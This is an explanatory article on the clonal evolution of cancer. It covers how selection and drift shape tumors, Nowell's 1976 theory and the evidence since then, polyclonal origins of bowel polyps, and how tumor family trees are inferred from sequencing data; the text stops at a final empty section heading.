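# Clonal evolution of cancer and branched diversity within tumors

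## What does it mean for a tumor to evolve?

Cancer is a group of diseases in which some of the body's own cells multiply when they should not and invade other tissues. The mass they form is a tumor. The cancer cells in a tumor usually all descend from one cell, but by the time a doctor finds the tumor, they are no longer identical because they have kept mutating. Some have also left far more descendants than others. Biologists call this process clonal evolution, and the theory that cancer develops this way dates to a 1976 paper by the American pathologist Peter Nowell.

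When cancer researchers say that a tumor evolves, they mean it literally. A population evolves by natural selection when its members vary, pass their variations on, and leave more or fewer surviving offspring because of them. Cells in a body meet those conditions. In *Clonal Evolution in Cancer*, Greaves and Maley (2012) treat cancer as a clear example of a Darwinian system, which evolves within a single patient over one to about fifty years.

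### How a cell acquires mutations

A human cell carries about six billion letters of DNA and has to copy all of them before it divides. The copying enzymes insert a wrong letter about once in every 100,000, or some 60,000 times per division. Proofreading and repair remove nearly all of these errors. The review *Links between DNA Replication, Stem Cells and Cancer* puts the remainder at roughly 0.3 to 3 mutations each time a cell copies its genome. Counts from human tissue are similar. *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development* (Yoshida, 2026) gives 2.4 to 3.8 new mutations per cell for the first division of the fertilized egg and 0.7 to 1.2 for later divisions.

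Mutations also arise without cell division, because DNA decays chemically and tobacco smoke and ultraviolet light damage it. Neurons do not divide, yet by Yoshida's figures they gain about 17 single-letter changes a year. Cells in the lining of the colon gain about 44, so a healthy colon cell carries about two thousand by age fifty. *Measuring single cell divisions in human tissues from multi-region sequencing data*, a study of 131 biopsies from 16 tumors, found that the tumors' mutation rates per division were 4 to 100 times those of healthy development.

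When DNA repair misses a change, the cell's descendants inherit it. Most changes do nothing, because they fall in DNA the cell does not use or leave the protein unchanged. A mutation with no appreciable effect on growth is called a *passenger mutation*. Occasionally, a mutation alters a gene that controls when a cell divides or dies, and the lineage grows or survives better than its neighbors. This is called a *driver mutation*. Bozic, Gerold and Nowak (2016), in *Quantifying Clonal and Subclonal Passenger Mutations in Cancer Evolution*, put the usual number of drivers in a tumor at two to eight, among dozens or hundreds of mutations in the protein-coding part of the genome alone.

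The labels depend on circumstances. A mutation that makes no difference today may decide which cells live once a drug arrives.

### Clones, selection and chance

A *clone* is all the cells descended from one ancestral cell. Sottoriva, Barnes and Graham (2017) point out in *Catch my drift?* that this definition means little unless we specify the ancestor, because any two cells on Earth share one. For a tumor's founding clone, the ancestor is the cell from which all the tumor's cancer cells descend. A *subclone* is a group of cells within the tumor that share mutations the rest of the tumor lacks. Mutations present in every cancer cell are *truncal*, because they sit on the trunk of the tumor's family tree. The differences among the cancer cells make up *intratumor heterogeneity*.

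Selection is one of two processes that change how common a lineage is. It favors lineages whose cells divide more often or die less often, and tumor cells die often enough to give it ample opportunity to act. Greaves and Maley note that cancer cells double in a day or two while tumors take around 60 to 200 days to double in size, so the great majority of the cells must die before they divide. Selection also happens in healthy tissue. According to Yoshida, clones with driver mutations often expand in normal organs without cancer developing.

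The other process is *genetic drift*, which is change through chance alone. Sottoriva and colleagues give a simple example in which four cells, none with any advantage, each divide in two, and then four of the eight offspring die at random. Of the 70 equally likely outcomes, 77% eliminate at least one of the four original lines in this single round, and about one in twelve leave only two. Losing four cells matters little among billions, but every new mutation starts in one cell, so drift strongly affects whether it survives at first.

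A *selective sweep* occurs when a fitter lineage spreads until it has replaced all others. The sweep makes every mutation in the lineage's founding cell truncal, including passengers. A truncal mutation may therefore have arisen after the cancer began, and it may not be useful to the cells that carry it. Drift can also make a mutation truncal. In the model of Bozic and colleagues, where a tumor grows from one cell and all mutations are neutral, the first new mutation whose lineage survives has a 60% chance of ending up in every cell if there are 99 deaths for every 100 divisions, and about a 4% chance if there are 72.

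### Two lineages, 5% apart

Population geneticists measure the strength of selection with the *selection coefficient*, *s*: the proportional growth advantage of one lineage over another. Suppose a tumor contains lineages A and B, and each generation B's cells leave 5% more surviving descendants than A's, so that *s* = 0.05. The ratio of B to A then grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation. If B starts with a share *p*, its share after *t* generations is

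*p*(1 + *s*)^*t* / [*p*(1 + *s*)^*t* + 1 − *p*].

If B starts at 1% of the cells, its share rises to 10% after 50 generations, when the factor is about 11.5, and to 99.4% after 200 generations, when the factor is about 17,300. At one division every four days, the rate Bozic and colleagues use for colorectal cancer, 200 generations take a little over two years.

The answer is touchy about what "5%" refers to. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, warns against treating a ratio of growth rates as if it were an advantage per generation. If B's growth rate per day is 5% higher, and the cells simply split in two and never die, the advantage per doubling is only about 3.5%. The size of the advantage and the starting share matter even more:

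| Case | B's share at start | After 50 generations | After 200 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% more descendants per generation | 1% | 10% | 99.4% |
| 5% higher growth rate, no cell death | 1% | 5.4% | 91% |
| 0.4% more descendants per generation | 1% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 5% more descendants per generation | one in a million | 0.001% | 1.7% |

Greaves and Maley cite the 0.4% in the third row as an estimate for the average driver, based on a fit to sequencing data from brain and pancreatic cancers. If it is roughly right, many drivers need far more than 200 generations to take over a population of cells.

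A's share can also fall while A is growing, because B is growing faster. If both lineages have room to grow, A may end up with more cells than it started with. A strict sweep, in which A disappears, requires A's cells to die faster than they divide.

This arithmetic assumes that B is already established. A new driver mutation begins in one cell, which may die by chance. The mathematics goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane in the 1920s, and *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022) explains it. The model assumes a large population of constant size in which the number of surviving offspring follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of 1 for ordinary cells and 1 + *s* for the mutant. For small *s*, the chance that the mutant lineage survives in the long run is about 2*s*. A mutation with a 10% advantage therefore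 disappears about 80% of the time, and one with a 5% advantage about 90% of the time. Most of these losses happen early. In the first generation alone, a cell with a 5% advantage has a 35% chance of leaving no descendants, compared with 37% for a cell with no advantage.

The 2*s* rule does not apply directly to tumors because they grow. Bozic and colleagues use a rule suited to growth, in which a new lineage dies out with a probability equal to its death rate divided by its division rate. They take values from 0.72, for fast-growing metastases (tumors seeded elsewhere in the body), to 0.99, for early tumors. If a driver raises one cell's division rate by 5%, its lineage's chance of survival rises only slightly in the fast-growing metastases, from 28% to 31%, but from 1% to nearly 6% in early tumors. Even with that large improvement, the fitter lineage still dies out about 94% of the time,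 so the same driver usually has to arise many times before one of its lineages survives.

### Four shapes a history can take

A tumor's family tree has the founding cell at its root and the sampled cells at its tips. Branch lengths usually show the number of mutations rather than years, and lineages that died out before sampling have no tip. Researchers commonly sort tumor histories into four types, each of which should produce a recognizable tree.

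In *linear evolution*, one sweep follows another. A lineage with a new driver replaces all the others, then a cell within it acquires the next driver and its descendants take over in turn. The resulting tree has a long trunk, which carries all the successful drivers and their passengers, and short branches that have grown since the last sweep. If some older lineages persist, the tree looks like a ladder, with side branches leaving the main stem one at a time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Phylogenetic and phylodynamic approaches to understanding the evolution of non-small cell lung cancer* that drift can also replace one variant with the next in a small enough population, and that the sequence of replacements does not show whether selection or drift caused them.

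A sweep takes time, and it can finish only if no rival driver appears elsewhere first. When rivals do appear, they slow each other's spread, which biologists call clonal interference, and several lineages persist side by side. This is *branched evolution*. Its tree has a trunk that splits into a few lasting limbs, usually of unequal size, each with its own drivers. The name is slightly unfortunate because all evolution branches. Turajlic, Sottoriva and colleagues (2019) explain in *Resolving genetic heterogeneity in cancer* that division and mutation keep producing cells that differ, and selection only removes some of the branches. Cancer researchers who speak of branched evolution usually assume that the limbs survived because of their drivers, but branching alone doesn't prove this.

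*Neutral evolution* is branching without selection. The founding cell already has every driver mutation the tumor will need, and the mutations that accumulate later don't change fitness enough to matter. All the drivers are therefore on the trunk of the tumor's evolutionary tree. Above the trunk, the tree branches evenly, with the number of branches doubling whenever the number of cells does, and no branch is larger than its age and chance would explain. Li and colleagues note that rapid growth also makes the outermost branches long compared with the inner ones. Such a tumor is still genetically diverse. Bozic and colleagues calculate that a tumor one centimeter across, with about a billion cells, contains some 15 million different passenger mutations in its protein-coding DNA, nearly all of them confined to a tiny fraction of the cells.

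In the fourth type, *punctuated evolution*, long quiet periods alternate with short bursts in which a cell acquires many changes, for instance when whole chromosomes break or go missing. Most cells damaged on that scale presumably die, but a rare one may flourish. The tree then has one very long branch, often the trunk, with many alterations and no forks along it, because hardly any cells with only some of the changes existed to leave descendants. The term comes from the paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who used "punctuated equilibrium" to describe long stretches of little change in the fossil record, separated by sudden shifts.

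A tumor can fit more than one of these four types. Linear and branched describe how many lineages survive, neutral describes whether they differ in fitness, and punctuated describes how fast the changes come. A tumor that undergoes one early burst and then grows with little further selection is both punctuated and close to neutral, a combination researchers call the Big Bang model. A tumor can also move from one type to another over time. Turajlic and colleagues regard neutral evolution as what happens between one driver and the next.

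### Where cancer departs from the textbook

Textbook evolution mostly concerns animals and plants that reproduce sexually. Sex shuffles genes, so two useful mutations that arose in different individuals can end up in the same descendant, and some offspring don't inherit their parents' harmful ones. Cancer cells reproduce by splitting, and each daughter gets the whole genome as one block. If two driver mutations arise in separate cells, no cell can have both unless the second arises again in the lineage that carries the first. Mildly harmful mutations also accumulate, because a lineage can lose them only if a chance mutation reverses them. *Population genetics of cancer cell clones* discusses this accumulation, which is known as Muller's ratchet. Clonal reproduction is convenient for researchers in one way, because every cell has exactly one parent and the tumor's history therefore forms a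 tree.

The population also grows, from one cell to hundreds of billions by Turajlic and colleagues' estimate. In a growing population, a mutation can become common just because it arose early. Bozic and colleagues consider a neutral mutation that arises when the tumor has 100 other cells and whose lineage survives. It ends up in about 1% of the tumor if no cells die, but its expected share is 63% if there are 99 deaths per 100 divisions, because so many of the other early lineages die out. Finding a mutation in most of a tumor's cells therefore does not show that the mutation helped them.

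Greaves and Maley write that once cancer cells can divide without limit, little may curb their expansion except the illness and death of the patient. An ordinary tumor's cells die with the patient, which ends its evolution. There are rare exceptions, such as the contagious facial cancer that Tasmanian devils spread by biting. Otherwise, each patient's cancer starts from a normal cell, so when the same driver genes are mutated in many patients, each tumor has acquired those mutations independently.

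## What did the 1976 theory claim, and how has it held up?

Nowell, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studied the chromosomes of cancer cells, proposed in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* that most tumors start from a single cell. In this theory, the cell's descendants become genetically unstable, so they produce altered cells more often than normal tissue does. Nearly all the altered cells die out, but occasionally one has an advantage over the others, and its descendants become the majority until an even fitter variant appears.

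### From T1 to T6

The paper's one diagram follows a tumor from left to right. A carcinogen turns a normal cell, N, into the first tumor cell, T1, which still has the usual 46 chromosomes but outgrows its neighbors. As its descendants multiply, errors in cell division give some of them the wrong number of chromosomes. Most of these variants, such as T3, die because their metabolism is faulty or the immune system destroys them. T2, which has 47 chromosomes, does better than T1 and becomes the predominant type, and later T4 overtakes T2. The last stage, T6, is the advanced cancer that doctors usually see. Its cells are aneuploid, meaning they have an abnormal number of chromosomes, and the exact set differs from patient to patient.

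The chromosome numbers are only an illustration. Nowell allowed for changes as small as a point mutation and as large as a doubling of the whole chromosome set. He also thought the pace varied widely, and that some tumors completed the entire sequence before they were big enough to see.

Nowell's 1976 diagram mostly shows linear evolution. He knew that several lineages could coexist in a tumor, but sequencing later found much more branching than he drew.

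Nowell did not present the idea as new. Since the 1950s, researchers who studied the chromosomes of transplanted tumors, including Sajiro Makino, Albert Levan and Theodore Hauschka, had described tumor "stemlines" that changed through selection. Armitage and Doll had also reached a stepwise theory from statistics in the 1950s, arguing that cancer rates rise with age as they would if a cell needed six or seven changes in sequence (Jolly and Van Loo, 2018, *Timing somatic events in the evolution of cancer*). Nowell thought his colleagues had paid too little attention to the instability that kept producing new variants.

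### The evidence in 1976

Nowell's evidence that tumors start from one cell included chromosome studies. In many tumors, every cell had the same abnormal chromosomes. Where the cells differed, they often still shared one or two distinctive "marker" chromosomes, which pointed to a common ancestor.

The second kind came from G6PD, an enzyme whose gene is on the X chromosome. Early in development, each cell of a female embryo shuts down one of its two X chromosomes at random, and its descendants keep the same one shut. Some women inherit two distinguishable forms of G6PD, so their normal tissues contain both. Their tumors typically contained only one. *Intestinal cancer stem cells marked by Bmi1 or Lgr5 expression*, a later mouse study that reviews this work, lists colon cancers among these single-form tumors.

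A single tumor whose cells all have the same active X is weak evidence that it grew from one cell, because two unrelated founding cells would match half the time, and three would match a quarter of the time. Finding the same result in many tumors is much stronger evidence. It is weaker evidence against several founders that sat side by side, since neighboring cells often descend from the same embryonic cell and so share an active X.

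The third kind of evidence came from cancers of plasma cells, the immune cells that make antibodies. Different plasma cell lineages make different antibodies, but each of these tumors almost always produced only one.

All of this evidence came from tumors that had already grown large enough to study. If several cells start a growth and one lineage later replaces the others, the tumor will still pass all three tests. The evidence therefore supports a common ancestor for the cells of a mature tumor, but it cannot show how many cells started the growth.

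The best evidence for sequential selection came from cancers that doctors had sampled repeatedly. In chronic granulocytic leukemia, now called chronic myeloid leukemia, 85 to 90% of typical patients had the Philadelphia chromosome, an abnormality that Nowell had helped discover in 1960. The disease usually stayed mild for several years and then accelerated, often as a new predominant lineage appeared with further changes, such as a second Philadelphia chromosome or an extra chromosome 8. Felix Mitelman had seen a similar pattern in virus-induced rat tumors, whose cells gained an extra chromosome 7, then 13, then 12 as they became less specialized. Nowell conceded that such correlations did not prove that the genetic changes caused the tumors to progress.

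Nowell was least sure about instability. Tumor cells made more errors per division than normal cells, but nobody knew why. He suggested that a gene might make division error-prone once activated, that a carcinogen might linger in the tissue, or that cells in a poorly nourished tumor might divide less accurately.

### Exceptions and predictions

Nowell deliberately limited his claim of a single-cell origin to "most" tumors. He made an exception for some virus-caused growths, such as genital warts, because a virus can infect several adjacent cells. He also made one for inherited conditions such as neurofibromatosis, in which every cell already carries a defect that makes a tumor more likely. He allowed that even an ordinary tumor might start from more than one cell, though from "at most, a very few."

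Nowell also allowed for *epigenetic* changes, which alter how active a gene is without altering its DNA sequence and which a cell can pass on when it divides. In his paper, "mutant" covers any heritable difference, including apparent changes in gene regulation. Some contemporaries argued that drug-resistant cells appeared too often for mutation to explain them. Nowell replied that they had used mutation rates from normal cells, which would be too low if tumors were unstable. He expected both genetic and epigenetic changes to matter, and his theory works with either, as long as cells inherit the change.

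The theory implied that if all the cells in a tumor descend from one, they should share whatever changed in that cell, and a treatment aimed at the shared change might kill them all. Imatinib, which US regulators approved in 2001, applies this idea to chronic myeloid leukemia by blocking the protein that the Philadelphia chromosome produces. Nowell was less hopeful about advanced solid cancers. Each had evolved differently, so each might need individual treatment, and he thought it would be easier to direct antibodies or immune cells against one patient's tumor than to design a drug for it. Even then, he warned, the tumor could produce a resistant subline. He recommended more research on how to control tumors before they reached an advanced stage.

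### A sequence for bowel cancer

The theory describes fitter variants succeeding one another but does not identify the mutations they carry. Bowel cancer was well suited to finding them because it often develops from benign polyps called adenomas, which doctors can remove at different stages and compare. In *Genetic alterations during colorectal-tumor development*, Vogelstein, Fearon and colleagues (1988) found mutations in the *ras* genes, which promote growth, in only 9% of adenomas smaller than one centimeter. Part of chromosome 18 was missing in 11 to 13% of earlier adenomas, 47% of advanced ones and 73% of cancers. Part of chromosome 17 was missing in 75% of cancers but seldom in adenomas.

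In *A genetic model for colorectal tumorigenesis*, Fearon and Vogelstein (1990) turned findings like these into a model that researchers now usually shorten to three genes. A cell first loses *APC*, a gene that restrains growth. It then acquires an overactive *KRAS*, one of the *ras* genes, and later loses *TP53*, a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing. In Nowell's diagram, the loss of *APC* would produce T1, and each later step would produce a new predominant lineage.

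Researchers infer the order of mutations from different patients' tumors because they can't remove a polyp and also observe whether it becomes a cancer. A mutation that is rare in adenomas and common in cancers may occur late, or it may occur early in the few adenomas that become cancers. The percentages would be the same in either case.

### The order of mutations in 2,658 cancers

Sequencing offers a way around this problem, because a single tumor's DNA contains some information about the order of events. Gerstung, Jolly and colleagues (2020), in *The evolutionary history of 2,658 cancers*, used it to study 38 types of cancer. Their method relies on gains of chromosomes. When a cell duplicates a chromosome, it also duplicates every mutation already on it, while mutations that arise afterward appear on only one copy. Suppose a cell goes from two copies to three, and *n*₂ mutations now appear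 on two copies and *n*₁ on one. The time of the gain is

*T* = 3*n*₂ / (2*n*₂ + *n*₁).

The duplicated chromosome had *n*₂ mutations when the gain happened, and the three copies carry (2*n*₂ + *n*₁)/3 on average, so *T* is the fraction that had accumulated by then. If *n*₂ is 20 and *n*₁ is 80, the average is 40 and *T* is 0.5. The count includes only mutations shared by all the sampled cancer cells. *T* is also a fraction of mutations rather than of years, and the two differ if the mutation rate changes.

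The bowel cancer sequence held up well. *APC* mutations were the most likely to come early, followed by *KRAS*, then *TP53* together with the loss of part of chromosome 17. Across all cancers, half of the early driver mutations were in 9 genes, while half of the later ones were spread over about 35. Nowell had expected something like this, writing that tumors would acquire certain similarities as they progressed and that in later stages different changes would suit different tumors. But the order is only a tendency, and Gerstung and colleagues call cancer evolution "far from deterministic".

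It is less certain how many driver mutations occur early. *Somatic evolutionary timings of driver mutations* (2018), which pooled 101 patient data sets from 11 earlier studies, classed only 26% of driver mutations as early and 33 to 45% as late. By contrast, Gerstung and colleagues found that only 8% of driver point mutations were confined to some of the cancer cells in a sample. Sampling may explain part of the gap. Gerstung's team had one sample from nearly every patient, and a driver found in every cancer cell of that sample may be absent from other parts of the tumor.

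Gerstung and colleagues' chromosome results fit Nowell's diagram less well. He drew the changes one at a time, but several gains seem to have happened at about the same time in 57% of the tumors with near-normal chromosome numbers that could be assessed. He also put visible chromosome changes after the first tumor cell, with a few exceptions. But in glioblastoma, a brain cancer, 90% of tumors had an extra chromosome 7, 19 or 20, and the gains fell within the first tenth of the mutation timeline. Gerstung and colleagues estimate that the extra chromosome 7 appears within the first 6 to 39 cell divisions, possibly during early development and so decades before the cancer.

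### Instability, and selection without it

Nowell's claim about instability has held up only in part. Gerstung and colleagues found that chromosomal instability increases in later stages, as he thought, but estimates of the increase in mutation rate vary widely. For one type of mutation that accumulates steadily with age, they infer that the rate in cancers is between one and ten times the normal rate. At the low end, point mutations accumulate about as fast in a tumor as in healthy tissue. The biopsy study in the previous section put the increase at 4 to 100 times per division.

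A lingering carcinogen looks like a poor general explanation for later mutations in tumors. Tobacco and ultraviolet light leave recognizable patterns of mutation, and both patterns make up a smaller share of later mutations than of early ones. In melanoma, the ultraviolet share typically falls to about a sixth of its early level. Mutations from faulty DNA repair become relatively more common in subclones, which is closer to Nowell's suggestion that a defect inside the cell is responsible.

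Healthy tissue gives a stronger reason to doubt that selection requires instability first. Gerstung and colleagues cite work by Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues, who reported widespread positive selection of mutations in normal skin in 2015 and, in 2018, mutant clones that spread through the esophagus with age. The colon, whose lining consists of millions of tiny glands called crypts, changes less. In people in their fifties, about 1% of crypts contain a driver mutation. That is still tens of thousands of crypts per person, and most people never develop bowel cancer.

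This complicates the first step of the diagram, the change from N to T1, which Nowell defined as some escape from growth control that gives a cell an advantage over the normal cells around it. By that definition, much of an older person's skin might count as tumor. He admitted that the definition was arbitrary, and the later findings suggest that no sharp boundary separates normal tissue from tumor. They also extend his theory by showing that mutation and selection operate in the body long before there is a tumor.

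### One cell or several?

The most direct challenge to Nowell's theory comes from early bowel tumors. A tumor is *monoclonal* if its abnormal cells come from one founding cell, and *polyclonal* if they come from several cells that became abnormal separately. An early hint that these tumors can be polyclonal came from a patient with familial adenomatous polyposis (FAP), an inherited defect in one copy of *APC* that causes hundreds of polyps. Only some of this patient's cells had a Y chromosome, and at least 76% of the smallest adenomas contained both cells with a Y chromosome and cells without one.

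Sadien, Adler and colleagues tested the idea in mice in *Polyclonality overcomes fitness barriers in Apc-driven tumorigenesis* (2024). They removed one copy of *Apc* throughout the gut lining, gave about 10% of the crypts random fluorescent colors, and then used a chemical to cause mutations. Of the tumors that contained any color, 40% were mixed, with either two colors or one color alongside uncolored glands. Separate tumors that grew into each other would also look mixed, but mixed tumors were no more common where tumors were crowded, and simulated collisions produced too few to account for the mixed tumors observed.

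The *Apc* mutations were consistent with the colors. Most single-color tumors had one inactivating mutation in the remaining copy of *Apc*, whereas about 80% of mixed-color tumors had two to nine. When the researchers cut mixed-color tumors apart by color, most pieces had their own *Apc* mutations. If one founding cell had started the tumor by losing *Apc*, all the pieces should have shared that cell's mutation.

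These mice resemble FAP patients, and Nowell had already made an exception for inherited defects, so the results from *sporadic* polyps, which occur in people without such a defect, matter more. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Study Reveals Colorectal Tumors Originate from Multiple Cells* (2024) describes a study by Lu and colleagues that used DNA barcodes to trace the ancestry of 260,922 mouse cells and then examined 102 sporadic human polyps. Vanderbilt University's *Determining the precise timing of cellular growth* (2024) reports that a third team also found several founding lineages in sporadic human polyps. *Polyclonal origins of human premalignant colorectal lesions* (2025) analyzed 123 tissue samples from six people with FAP.

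| Source | Growths examined | Polyclonal |
|---|---|---|
| Sadien and colleagues | Mice with one copy of *Apc* removed | 40% of colored tumors |
| Sadien and colleagues | Mice with normal *Apc* | about 60% of 22 colored tumors |
| Sadien and colleagues | Mice with an overactive *Kras* | about 10% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Sporadic human polyps | 29% (30 of 102) |
| *Polyclonal origins of human premalignant colorectal lesions* | Benign polyps, people with FAP | 40% |
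| *Polyclonal origins of human premalignant colorectal lesions* | Polyps with precancerous changes, people with FAP | 28% |

Nowell's claim was about tumors in general. The 2024 human studies suggest that polyps, which are not yet cancers, often begin with several lineages and that one of them later takes over. Chen, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Many are called but few are chosen*, note that the polyclonal polyps in the Lu study were smaller and less malignant than the monoclonal ones. Ferrandon, Kalady and van Neerven (2025), in *Redefining familial adenomatous polyposis*, add that *KRAS* mutations are much more common in monoclonal polyps, and propose that such a mutation lets one lineage grow without help from the others. If so, a selective sweep would explain why Nowell's mature tumors all looked as though they came from one cell.

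But this history, like the 1988 sequence, comes mainly from comparing different patients' polyps, and polyps that start from one cell may just be more likely to become dangerous. The mouse experiments don't settle the question either. Sadien and colleagues found that the share of mixed tumors rose over time while the number of tumors did not, which suggests that growing tumors recruit mutant neighbors. A mixed tumor may therefore have started from one cell. *Intestinal cancer stem cells marked by Bmi1 or Lgr5 expression* likewise reports that colon tumors in mice go from monoclonal to polyclonal as they progress. In another mouse study, *Advanced Intestinal Cancers often Maintain a Multi-Ancestral Architecture*, cells from different founders invaded the muscle of the bowel wall together, so a tumor can become malignant without one founder's descendants taking over.

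Most researchers still think that most tumors start from one cell, according to the review *Beyond the chaos* (2026), but the review also describes growing evidence that a significant share do not. That share is hard to estimate for human cancers. Methods that reconstruct a tumor's history from its DNA generally begin by identifying a founding clone, and Sadien and colleagues suspect that this causes tumors with several founders to be underreported.

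## How is a tumor's family tree worked out from DNA?

Researchers can't watch a patient's tumor grow cell by cell, so they work out its family tree from the mutations in the cells they remove. They usually use *bulk sequencing*, which reads DNA from many thousands of cells mixed together. It measures how common each mutation is but rarely shows whether two mutations were in the same cell, which researchers have to infer to build the tree.

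### From tissue to cell fractions

A laboratory extracts the DNA from a piece of tumor, breaks it into short fragments and sequences them. Software then matches each fragment's sequence, called a *read*, to its place in the human genome. The number of reads that cover a position is the *depth*, which often averages 30 or somewhat more in whole-genome sequencing. Researchers usually sequence healthy tissue from the patient too, so they can exclude the variants the patient inherited.

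The *variant allele frequency* (VAF) of a mutation is the share of reads at its position that carry it. If 12 of 40 reads carry the mutation, its VAF is 0.3. The VAF is usually lower than the share of cancer cells that have the mutation, because healthy cells in the sample contribute reads without it and a mutated cancer cell usually still has a normal copy of the same DNA on the matching chromosome. Copy-number alterations, which are gains or losses of stretches of DNA, also change the VAF.

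Researchers therefore convert the VAF into a *cancer cell fraction* (CCF), the estimated share of the sample's cancer cells that carry the mutation. Dentro, Wedge and Van Loo (2017), in *Principles of reconstructing the subclonal architecture of cancers*, explain the calculation, which comes to

CCF = VAF × [purity × tumor copy number + 2 × (1 − purity)] ÷ [purity × copies carrying the mutation].

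*Purity* is the share of the sample's cells that are cancer cells. The first bracket is the average number of copies of that position per cell, including healthy cells, which have two copies each. Multiplying it by the VAF gives the average number of mutated copies per cell. Dividing by purity converts this to the average per cancer cell. Dividing again by the number of mutated copies in each cell that carries the mutation gives the fraction of cancer cells that carry it.

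For example, a sample might have a purity of 0.7 and mutations in DNA with the normal two copies. Group A's mutations have a VAF of 0.245, so their CCF is 0.245 × 2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.70. Group B's VAF of 0.14 gives a CCF of 0.40, and group C's VAF of 0.07 gives 0.20. A truncal mutation would have a VAF of 0.35.

Using the wrong copy number can make it look as if there are subclones that don't exist. Suppose all the cancer cells have three copies of a chromosome, and a truncal mutation is on one of them. Its VAF will be about 0.26. With a copy number of three, the formula correctly gives a CCF of 1, but with a copy number of two it gives 0.74, and the mutation looks like a member of group A.

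Programs estimate purity and copy number mainly from positions where the patient inherited a different DNA letter from each parent. In healthy cells, each letter should appear in about half the reads. If every cancer cell gains an extra copy of one parent's chromosome, the split becomes 67 to 33 in a pure tumor, but only 64 to 36 if a quarter of the cells are healthy. Programs look for the combination of purity and copy numbers that best explains these splits across the genome. Whole-genome doubling, which leaves a cell with twice its previous set of chromosomes, is hard to spot because the split stays even. If a program misses it, truncal mutations on a single copy will seem to be in half of the cancer cells.

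The number of mutated copies per cell is also an estimate. Dentro and colleagues first apply the formula without it, which gives the CCF multiplied by that number. If the result is 1 or more, they round it to the nearest whole number to estimate the number of copies. If it is below 1, they assume one copy and treat the mutation as subclonal.

### Grouping the mutations

At ordinary depth, a single mutation's CCF is very imprecise. With 30 reads and a purity of 0.7, one extra mutant read raises the CCF by almost 0.1, and the standard error for a group A mutation is about 0.22. But the cell that founds a subclone already carries many passenger mutations, which should all have the same CCF. Averaging 100 of them cuts the error to about 0.02. Whole-genome sequencing can work at low depth because, according to Dentro and colleagues, it detects nearly a hundred times as many mutations as sequencing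 the protein-coding DNA alone.

PyClone, a widely used program from 2014, groups mutations by CCF using a statistical model called a Dirichlet process, which doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. In outline, the program assigns each mutation either to an existing group, favoring large groups whose CCF fits the mutation's reads, or to a new one. It repeats this many times, then reports how often each pair of mutations ended up in the same group. *PyClone-VI* (Gillis and Roth, 2020) introduced a faster approximation, which lets researchers apply the method to whole genomes.

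### Ordering the groups

To turn groups into a tree, most methods assume that each mutation arises only once in the tumor and that descendants never lose it. Under this *infinite sites assumption*, two groups are either nested, with every cell of one also belonging to the other, or share no cells.

Groups A and B have CCFs of 0.70 and 0.40, which add up to 1.10, so at least 10% of the cancer cells must carry both sets of mutations. The groups therefore can't be separate branches, and B, the smaller one, must lie inside A. Jiao, Vembu and colleagues call this the *sum rule* in *Inferring clonal evolution of tumors from single nucleotide somatic mutations* (2014), while other researchers call it the pigeonhole principle.

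The rule doesn't settle where group C belongs. A and C add up to only 0.90, so they may be separate. But C is also small enough to fit inside A alongside B, or inside B. A second region of the tumor can decide between these trees if it contains the subclones in different proportions:

| Position of C | Cells in the first region | CCFs of A, B and C in a second region that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
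| Separate from A | 10% trunk only, 30% A, 40% A+B, 20% C | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 |
| Inside A, beside B | 30% trunk only, 10% A, 40% A+B, 20% A+C | 0.80, 0.10, 0.30 |
| Inside B | 30% trunk only, 30% A, 20% A+B, 20% A+B+C | 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 |

In the top row, A is more common than C in the first region and less common in the second. A subclone cannot be more common than the one that contains it, so neither can be inside the other. Jiao and colleagues call this the *crossing rule*. In the middle row, A and C add up to 1.10 in the second region, more than 1, so C must be inside A, while B and C cross and so must be separate. In the bottom row, A and C also add up to more than 1, so C must again be inside A. B and C add up to 1.10, more than A's 0.80, so C must also be inside B.

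Jiao and colleagues point out that CCFs from a single sample can never rule out a linear tree. In the example, the chain from A to B to C always fits. CCFs from one bulk sample can therefore show that two groups are nested, but not that a tumor has branched. There is an exception when two mutations are close enough for one pair of reads to cover both, because those reads show whether the mutations are on the same piece of DNA. Dentro and colleagues say such pairs of mutations are rare.

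Group C may be more than one subclone, because a program would merge two separate subclones that each had a CCF of 0.20. Group B can't be two separate subclones, because both would have to fit inside A, and their CCFs of 0.40 would add up to 0.80, which is more than A's 0.70.

The number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of groups. Ten groups can form a billion different rooted trees, according to the formula in *Inferring and summarizing tumor phylogenies from bulk DNA data* (Qi, Schmidt and El-Kebir, 2026). The sum and crossing rules eliminate most of them, but many equally plausible trees often remain, and a published tree may be just one of these.

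### Sequencing one cell at a time

Single-cell sequencing avoids much of this inference because it shows directly which mutations occur in the same cell. But a cell has only two copies of most of its DNA, so a laboratory has to copy the DNA many times before sequencing it. The copying introduces errors and sometimes misses one of the two copies, which can hide a mutation. Occasionally, two cells are sequenced as one. If one has the mutations of A and B and the other has those of C, they will look like a single cell with all three, which supports the wrong tree. According to *PhyClone* (Hurtado, Bouchard-Côté and Roth, 2025), cost and technical problems still limit the method's use on patients' tumors.

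| | One bulk sample | Bulk samples from several regions | Single cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which mutations occur together? | Sometimes inferable, if the groups are large | More often inferable | Observed directly, apart from copying errors and doubled cells |
| Can it separate two subclones of equal size? | Rarely | Yes, if their sizes differ in another region | Usually |
| What limits the detection of rare subclones? | Depth | Depth, though a subclone may be common in another region | Number of cells sequenced |
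| Does it show that a mutation is truncal? | Only for that sample | Only for the sampled regions | Only for the sequenced cells |

Researchers can also use single-cell data to check bulk methods. Jiao and colleagues tested their program, PhyloSub, on bulk data from a leukemia patient whose cells other researchers had tested individually. The single-cell test covered 100 to 200 cells and found three subclonal lineages. PhyloSub gave two of them a probability above 0.96. A single-cell test of that size can miss a lineage that makes up less than 1% of the cells, so it is an imperfect standard too.

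### Programs and their accuracy

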